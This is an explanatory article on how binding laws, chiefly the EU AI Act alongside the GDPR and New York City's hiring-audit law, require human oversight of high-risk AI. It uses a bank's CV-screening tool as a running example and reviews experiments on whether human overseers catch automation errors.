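# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems in binding law

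## What it means for a law to require human oversight

In AI law, human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, overrule and stop an AI system while it is in use. The European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and some US states now have binding laws that require this oversight, or human review of individual decisions, when organisations use software to hire, lend, police or dismiss. The laws differ in where in the process they place the person and what that person must be able to do.

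A law can require human oversight at different stages of an AI system's use. Suppose a bank buys a screening tool that scores job applicants' CVs, then interviews the top scorers and rejects the others by email. Before the sale, the law can require the software company to build the tool so that a recruiter can understand what a score means and set it aside. When the bank makes its decision, the law can forbid it to reject anyone on the score alone. After a rejection, the law can give the applicant a right to have a person review the case.

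Each of these leaves a gap. Good design reaches every customer of the software company, but it cannot make a busy recruiter use the controls. A right of appeal helps only applicants who know that software scored them and take the trouble to appeal. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on every low score formally satisfies the rule about the decision itself, because a person is still deciding.

### Who does the overseeing, and how

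The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, gives a similar example, in which the developer of a CV-screening tool is a typical "provider" and a bank that uses the tool is a typical "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. (US state laws usually say "developer" where the EU says "provider".) Software that filters job applications falls in the Act's "high-risk" class, which covers listed sensitive uses and safety-relevant parts of regulated products. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to assign a suitably equipped person (the overseer) to oversee the tool.

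Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms but not "human oversight", so the term's meaning has to come from elsewhere in the Act. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) start by asking whether a decision would still be issued if the person did nothing. In some arrangements it would not, as when a bank sends no rejection until a recruiter approves it. In others, the decision is issued by default and the person can at most stop it, as when rejections go out every evening unless a recruiter watching the process holds one back. These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively, though people use both phrases loosely. A standard scale of automation places them at neighbouring levels: at level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the difference between these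 levels is one of kind, because a person's silence prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

The timing of oversight also affects what it can correct. A recruiter who watches the queue live can prevent the applicant in the example from being rejected. A manager who reads the logs each month can lower the cut-off for the next round, but this applicant will already have received the email. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as letting the tool rank candidates but never reject them, and revise those limits after seeing results. Baum and Laux count all of this as corrective involvement, but only live monitoring can change an individual outcome before it takes effect.

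Assigning someone to approve decisions or monitor a system guarantees little by itself. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and actually in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on each file and does so without judging it therefore controls whether a decision goes ahead but does not oversee the system. A recruiter can both approve files and watch for faults in the tool, but a person who helps run a process is badly placed to criticise it. Where a bank cannot spare a second person for live monitoring, Baum and Laux suggest that somebody independent should at least review the overall pattern of decisions.

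The main reason to doubt nominal overseers is automation bias. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the provision on human oversight, names this bias and describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. In the bank, a recruiter with this bias would read a weak score first and then judge the CV to be weak.

### Two legal designs

The older way to require human oversight is to restrict decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the regulation's explanatory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A bank that rejects job applicants on a score alone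 therefore needs one of the regulation's exceptions, but it does not need one if a recruiter makes the decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, regardless of who makes the final decision. Because this obligation attaches to the product, it exists before there is any applicant to protect.

Baum and Laux think the AI Act's newer design is potentially stronger than the GDPR's. They argue that, as worded, Article 22 of the GDPR is satisfied by even perfunctory human approval, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who could really have intervened. They have a point about the wording, but they compare the bare text of the GDPR with a well-implemented version of the AI Act, which slightly favours the AI Act. EU data protection authorities partly addressed the weakness in Article 22 in 2017,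 when, as Rijo recounts, they said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Under a supervision duty like Article 14's, a bank can also have a trained overseer with full authority to intervene and still send out a rejection that nobody read. The AI Act's drafters seem to have recognised this problem in at least one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

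### Human involvement as a duty and as a way out

The two designs give employers opposite incentives. Adding a recruiter does not take the bank's screening tool out of the AI Act, because the Act lists software that filters job applications whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under a rule against solely automated decisions, adding a recruiter can take the decision outside the rule, so the employer has a reason to spend only as much on human review as it takes to avoid the rule.

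New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish the results and notify applicants. It does not require human oversight, but it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city department in charge read those words narrowly. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law in practice, a tool was covered only if the employer relied on its output alone, gave that output more weight than any other single criterion, or let it overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. A bank that gave the score the same weight as the recruiter's reading of the CV would not need an audit. Two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each described its internal process.

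Some months after the law took effect in July 2023, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the study and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers do not establish mass evasion, because some of the employers may have used no such tool, sent their notices by email, or been waiting for an auditor. Others may have decided that their recruiters' role put them outside the law. Nobody without investigatory powers could tell these cases apart, so a missing audit was not evidence of a breach, which is the problem the study's title refers to. For anyone drafting a law, this is arguably worse than a measured rate of non-compliance, because the exemption for human involvement also hid how many employers were using it.

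A legislature can make a law on automated decisions harder to avoid by defining what human involvement requires. Usually the person must have the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and must actually weigh the case. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement, and most disputes over automated decisions depend on whether it was present.

### From the French data law to the ethics guidelines

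Restrictions on automated decisions have from the start let some decision-makers avoid them by involving a person. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of the French data protection law of January 1978. Its second article barred court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour from having automated profiling as their basis, but barred administrative and private decisions of that sort only from having it as their *sole* basis. Human involvement could therefore make a decision based partly on profiling lawful for an employer, but not for a judge. The third article gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them.

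Only a few countries copied the French before the EU generalised the weaker rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the Commission's reasons. In 1990 the Commission worried that people would lose any influence over decisions that large institutions made based on their "data shadow". By 1992 it also feared that, because a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The AI Act put the term for this problem, automation bias, into law more than thirty years later. The Commission's example was also a job-seeker, whose application an employer should not reject solely on the result of a computerised psychological test.

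Bygrave recognized that "solely" could not be read literally, because people write the software, so no decision would ever be wholly automated and the article would cover nothing. He proposed that a decision counts as solely automated when no person exercises real influence on the outcome, even if someone's name is on the decision. Regulators later adopted a similar test.

Bygrave was still not very hopeful about the article. The right applied only if four conditions held: there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and that processing evaluated aspects of someone's personality. He compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one condition did. Governments could also choose how to implement it. Belgium prohibited such decisions outright, while Norway left it to each person to object. Someone who objected successfully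 won only a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, and the organisation did not have to change those criteria. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the word "solely".

The idea of supervising the system, as opposed to limiting the decision, came into EU policy through non-binding ethics guidelines, which a group of experts convened by the Commission published in 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists their seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". The University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems* lists the accepted ways of meeting this requirement as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, the last meaning that people keep control over whether and how to use a system. The AI Act drew on this work and made oversight, until then a voluntary principle, a property that companies'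 products must have.

### What "human-centric" commits anyone to

The guidelines also gave the EU the slogan "human-centric" AI. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, and the preamble repeats the phrase. Under Recital 6, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, AI should "serve as a tool for people" and increase human well-being. The Act never defines "human-centric". *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) records the definition in the expert group's glossary, under which human values should be central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, with respect for fundamental rights and for the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. The Commission's guide to the Act defines a human-centric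 approach more plainly, as making sure that AI applications comply with fundamental rights legislation.

On that reading, the word "human-centric" adds no duty to those that already exist. A purpose clause or a recital can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear article, but a provider cannot breach one, and no authority can fine a company for not being human-centric enough. The enforceable duties are in the specific articles, including Article 14. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, called the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". The second phrase seems fair as a comment on the approach's legal content.

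Krištofík goes further, arguing that insisting on human oversight presupposes a person capable of meaningful control, and that the opacity of machine learning makes such a person hard to find. He proposes a jurisprudence that gives up the sharp line between human and machine, which will not persuade everyone and is far from anything a regulator could apply. But his doubt about oversight does not depend on that proposal. Whether a recruiter can spot a bad score is a question of fact, and legislators cannot settle it by assuming that the recruiter can.

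### Five questions to ask of any such law

A legal requirement for human oversight means little until we know exactly what it requires, who must carry it out, who checks, what the penalties are and who can complain. New York's rules, as *Null Compliance* reports them, show how a weak provision on one of these points can undo a strong provision on another.

- **What is required?** An audit, its publication and a notice. Employers did not have to offer a human alternative unless some other law, such as disability law, obliged them to.
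- **Of whom?** Employers only, although most of them lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the inner workings that an auditor needs.
- **Who checks?** A city department that acted on complaints and had no power under the law to go looking for breaches. When the study appeared, its authors knew of no complaint.
- **What does a breach cost?** Between $500 and $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 over a year. A discrimination claim could cost far more, and a published audit might supply the evidence for one, so an employer could reasonably prefer the fine.
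- **Who can complain?** Applicants could go to the department but, on the authors' reading, had no right to sue under the law. Few would have known that they had anything to complain about, since the employer decided whether its tool was covered and a rejected applicant had no way to see how much weight the score had carried.

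## The EU AI Act: systems built so that people can oversee them

Under the AI Act, the provider (here the software company) must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer (here the bank) must assign capable people to oversee it. These duties apply only if the CV-screening tool is high-risk. For hiring and the Act's other listed uses, they start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

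### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. The first covers products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

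The EU narrowed the product route in July 2026. AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the change.

The CV-screening tool is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment systems, in particular those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. A company that advertises its product as a way to shortlist applicants cannot avoid the high-risk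 class by calling it a document organiser in the manual.

A recruitment tool is still high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. When the Commission considers adding new uses to Annex III, however, one criterion is whether a person can override the system's output.

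### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

An AI system used for a purpose listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Under Article 6(3), this exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting every CV to the same template.
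- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a recruiter's interview notes.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. It might flag that one recruiter rejects foreign degrees more often than colleagues do.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as collecting all the documents for one vacancy.

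The exemption never covers profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that scores applicants does this, so its maker cannot claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation for the recruiter's decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to any authority that asks for them. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews the assessment beforehand. They also point out that a system meant only to support a human decision may in practice determine it if the person relies on the system too much. The Act's safeguard against this over-reliance, in Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems and therefore not to exempted ones.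 Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address the safeguard in their self-assessment.

In hiring, the profiling rule closes much of this gap, because most tools that could sway a recruiter evaluate individual applicants. A tool that only summarises each application is a less certain case. A summary that leaves out a qualification can keep someone from getting an interview, but a provider could argue that summarising without scoring is not evaluating. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on such questions and put a draft out for comment until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests, based on the draft, that the exemption could prove narrower than many providers expect.

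### Military systems and regulated products

The Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers any type of organisation, including private contractors. Because it is limited to those purposes, the Act still applies to a police force's use of a face-recognition product that an army also buys. But the Act does not require human oversight of a system that selects targets for a weapon, even though its errors can do far more harm than those of a system that screens job applicants.

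Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and certain other civilian products, so sector-specific laws have to supply any equivalent requirements. For other regulated products, the July 2026 amendments require the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act. In those cases, the Commission may limit the Act's duties, including human oversight, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. None of this affects the CV-screening tool, which is not part of a regulated product.

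### What the software company must build

Article 14, in the text published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in proper use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse departs from the intended purpose, but the provider could expect it from ordinary human behaviour. If the manual tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, but the company can foresee that busy recruiters will reject everyone below 60, it has to design for those recruiters too.

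The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that sorts CVs a recruiter reads anyway. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure could be a button for overruling the score, and a deployer's measure could be a rule that a recruiter must open each CV before rejecting it. The provider must identify the deployer's measures before sale and describe them in the instructions. The first paragraph's design requirement prevents a provider from building nothing and putting everything in the manual, which the third paragraph might allow if read alone.

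To see what effective oversight would involve, it helps to know how a CV-screening tool works. Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe five stages. The tool extracts facts such as job titles and dates from each CV. It then converts the CV and the job description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It scores the applicant by how similar the two vectors are, ranks all the applicants, and passes a shortlist to a recruiter, who decides. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the CV's vector *c* and the job's vector *j*:

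score = (*c* · *j*) / (|*c*| |*j*|)

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors converge. Recruiters can see which words raised a score in an older tool that counts shared keywords, but they can't get this information from a cosine score. Some newer tools use a language model to do both the extraction and the scoring in a single step, which makes the process even harder to inspect.

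Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and one annex of the Act into 488 questions for providers of such tools. One question is at which stages human oversight takes place. This matters a great deal to applicants, because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can remove a weak applicant but cannot add a strong one whom the tool ranked too low. If the tool misreads the dates in an unusual CV and the applicant drops to 300th place, nobody will notice. For oversight to protect the people most likely to suffer from an error, the software company would have to let recruiters see some of the rejected CVs, perhaps a random sample or a list of those the tool had trouble reading.

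### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but the Act does not prescribe particular features. The suggestions below for the CV-screening tool draw partly on the questions from Punzi and colleagues.

| The overseer must be able to | The software company could build | The bank could arrange |
|---|---|---|
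| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Accuracy figures for different jobs and groups of applicants; alerts when scores shift | Training, and regular checks on who gets through |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the score only after the recruiter has recorded a view | Enough time to read each CV |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons for each score, such as which change to the CV would have altered it | Training on what the score leaves out |
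| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the tool at all | Controls for correcting a misread CV and moving an applicant up; a log of changes | Authority to use these controls without asking a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control that also holds back unsent rejections | A manual process to fall back on |

The last ability, stopping the system, is easier to picture for a machine than for office software. A robot arm is usually safe once it stands still. If the bank discovers a fault after the tool has scored 2,000 applicants, stopping it protects the next applicant but doesn't help those it has already ranked too low. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers what happens to cases the system processed before the halt. They also ask whether the system can withhold an output when its uncertainty is very high, which would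 send difficult CVs to a person even if nobody had noticed a problem.

### When the provider does not know how its own tool works

Many software companies now build on a language model that they rent from another company. If a CV-screening tool uses such a model, the tool's provider is still fully responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. But Punzi and colleagues show that the provider may lack the information it needs to meet them.

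The Act requires the model's developer to prepare detailed technical documentation, including the training method and the reasons for the main design choices, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities are entitled to it. Companies that build on the model are entitled to a shorter, more general description, which trade secrecy can limit further. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers divides access in much the same way. The Act also requires the developer and the tool's provider to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs, but a small software company has little bargaining power over a large model developer. The AI Office is supposed to recommend standard terms for these agreements but had not yet published them when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

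If the recruiter asks the language model why it gave an applicant 54, it will produce a fluent answer that may not describe what determined the score. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unreliable and ask providers how they deal with this. A persuasive but false explanation could leave a recruiter worse off than no explanation. The team's questions can help find such weaknesses, but they come without pass marks, and nobody has yet tested them in user studies. The team also included no job applicants, which it says it wants to correct.

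### Approving each case and planting errors

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that goes further than the Act in suggesting how to comply. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) includes two worked examples, an insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments. It generally recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It advises against letting the system act first and having a person correct it later, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. It also recommends that the system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision.

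Under this advice, the bank's recruiter would need to approve every rejection. That gives each applicant a chance of human attention, but it also creates repetitive work, which tends to lead people to click "approve" automatically. Besides an independent review of the overall pattern, Baum and Laux suggest that the software should flag where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The records that AESIA recommends would help identify automatic approval. If a recruiter agreed with the tool in all 1,000 cases, either the tool is excellent or the recruiter is no longer reading the applications.

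AESIA's other main idea, a "forced error" mode, is a way to tell which. The provider adds this mode to deliberately produce some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the deployer sees whether its staff notice them. In the welfare example, the system proposes a payment that does not fit the family's income, and the official must spot and correct this. For the CV-screening tool, the bank could give a clearly qualified applicant a very low score. AESIA restricts the mode to testing and training because a planted error in real use could harm someone. The restriction is sensible, but it weakens the test, since staff who know they are in an exercise will probably be more careful than usual.

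### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is using a camera to find wanted people in a crowd. The definition excludes face unlock on a phone, which only checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and the system's logs must record who those people were.

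EU or national law can waive the second person's confirmation for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to arrest or refusal of entry, so the exception removes the extra check where people may need it most. Other limits still apply. For example, when police search recorded footage, Article 26 forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but this demands much less than two separate confirmations. Police also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority for most such searches.

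### What the bank must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must ensure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose. The bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Before using such a system on its staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives.

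Under a special rule, financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor a system if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This makes sense for credit scoring, which financial supervisors already examine. But the wording does not limit the rule to financial uses, so a bank could claim that it also covers a hiring tool, even though financial supervisors have little reason to examine hiring decisions.

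Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. It does not specify how many CVs one recruiter may handle or how long a review should take. Member states may adopt laws that give workers more protection.

Article 27 of the Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. The bank would therefore need an assessment for software that scores borrowers but not for software that screens CVs. A city council would need one for the same CV-screening software. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, how the deployer will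 implement human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the national authority. The deployer doesn't have to show that its oversight works, so a council could comply without testing whether its recruiters catch mistakes.

Applicants get a right of their own only after the decision. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to explain clearly the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. It would not have to reconsider the application or have another person review it. The explanation would also be limited by the bank's own information. The bank gets this from the software company, which may itself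 depend on what a model developer chose to disclose.

### What would count as failure

A wrong rejection does not by itself breach Article 14 or 26, because both articles concern people's ability to oversee a system and do not guarantee a correct result. The software company does not comply if a recruiter cannot find out what the score means or cannot overrule it, or if the instructions do not describe the oversight measures. The bank does not comply if it assigns oversight to a trainee who is not allowed to overrule the tool, or if it keeps using the tool after noticing signs that the scores are unfairly low for one group.

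The hardest case is when everyone has complied on paper. Suppose a trained recruiter with full authority approves 400 rejections in an hour, or one every nine seconds. Nobody can assess a CV that quickly, so there is a strong argument that the bank did not provide "the necessary support". The bank would reply that the Act sets no minimum time. The software company might say that its manual warned against automation bias and that the bank set the recruiter's workload.

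### The dispute over automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism concerns this kind of case. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, and as far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Psychologists trace the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the outcome and how a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the rest, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, never mentions automation bias. The law thus places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less influence over the bias, and requires it only to help overseers stay aware of it.

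They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. A warning does not give a recruiter more time, and measures that do reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, need not make anyone more aware of it. Providers might also cast doubt on the scores so often that recruiters start to reject good advice, and those errors would harm applicants too.

This account is right about the clause on awareness but too pessimistic about the Act as a whole, and the best reply comes partly from Laux and Ruschemeier themselves. The list of five abilities serves to implement the earlier paragraphs of Article 14, which require oversight to be effective. A provider has therefore not complied if it only issues a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier add that Article 26's requirements for competence, training and support should be read together with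 Article 14, and that this reading would oblige deployers to deal with the causes they control.

Other parts of the Act support this reading. Article 14 explicitly mentions interface design and context of use. Its reference to foreseeable misuse covers the recruiter who follows the score without thinking, because that behaviour is very predictable. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to consider the experience and training they can expect of a deployer's staff and the setting in which those staff will probably work. A provider that knows its customers process thousands of CVs with two recruiters therefore cannot design for someone with unlimited time. It could, for example, make the tool slow down or require a written reason when a recruiter rejects candidates too quickly. It could also state in the instructions, which the bank must follow, how many CVs a recruiter can reasonably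 review in a day.

This reply is limited because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the provider can do little about understaffing at the bank. The provider also has a commercial reason not to prescribe generous staffing, since customers buy these tools to save labour. Even if it prescribed a daily limit, the bank could invoke its freedom to organise its own resources. The Act therefore addresses design as a cause of automation bias, if authorities take the word "effectively" seriously, but it addresses working conditions only through the vague phrase "necessary support".

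The strongest part of the criticism is that automation bias is hard to prove. It is a tendency, so a single bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. To recognise a biased decision, one also has to know what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which the provider of a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised level. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter. If the overseer accepts the result, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they judged it carefully or simply trusted the tool.

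Laux and Ruschemeier expect that expert witnesses will have to examine the conditions of oversight instead, for example by checking the time stamps on decisions. The time stamps on the 400 rejections would be damning. They also want the technical standards that will detail the Act's requirements to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the meaning of effective oversight can change with the evidence. AESIA's planted errors would make proof easier still, because the tester knows the right answer in advance and can collect many decisions from the same person. An employer that had run such a test could show how often its recruiters caught the errors, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires one.

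## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

The AI Act's oversight requirements are based on the assumption that a competent person with suitable controls will notice when a high-risk system is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on groups including doctors, recruiters, lenders and programmers. In some experiments people corrected most of the system's errors, but in others they missed most of them or added so many of their own that the system would have done better alone.

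### Green's two objections

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because officials are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

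Green's examples include mistakes in both directions. Police in London who checked matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The London result is clearer evidence of error, because a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may know something the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This does not easily explain the racial difference, though. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

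Green's second objection is that oversight rules make governments comfortable with systems they should not use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and that if it can change one, the judge has to catch its errors. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without showing what that person changes.

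### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also shift responsibility to the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a system's failure on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The title compares the operator, who protects the technology by absorbing blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

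In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. The two junior pilots had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they steer. They misjudged the emergency, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic within five minutes, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed insufficient training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

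After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

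The manufacturer sometimes takes the blame instead of the operator, as happened after the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish notes that the fault had already been found, after months of inquiry, by the time the press reported the accidents. Her account also concerns public perceptions of blame, and a court may divide responsibility differently. But the bank could easily discipline the recruiter who approved 400 rejections in an hour, even though it set the workload.

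### How review can add errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong output and overturning a correct one. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share *h* of those, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors they add.

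In an example with invented numbers, a CV-screening tool processes 10,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong, or 500. Recruiters catch 40% of these errors, leaving 300. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 285 errors, and the total rises to 585. If they overturn only 1%, they add 95, and the total falls to 395. The recruiters catch the same share of the tool's errors in both cases, but they improve the results only in the second.

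Review reduces errors only when *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With the numbers above, recruiters must wrongly overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. If the software company cuts the tool's error rate to 1% and recruiters still catch 40% of the errors, the limit drops to about 0.4%, so a better tool is harder to improve by review. Green describes the same difficulty, noting that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

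The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a legislator might reasonably accept some extra interviews for weak applicants in exchange for fewer wrongful rejections.

### Doctors reading scans

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI help. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, presents this as a failure of Article 14(4)(b), the AI Act's clause on automation bias. The figure is correct, but the study's other results are much more favourable to human oversight.

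Each clinician looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. Across 8,000 readings in each condition, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. In 132 of those 290 errors (45.5%), the clinician had been right alone but switched to the AI's wrong answer.

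The published breakdown also gives the values needed for the formula. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of the readings (*e*). The clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those (*h*), and they rejected only about 0.7% of the AI's correct diagnoses (*f*). The resulting error rate is 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone. There was some automation bias, since the clinicians alone would have been right in about 77% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but its effect was much smaller than the benefit of the AI's help.

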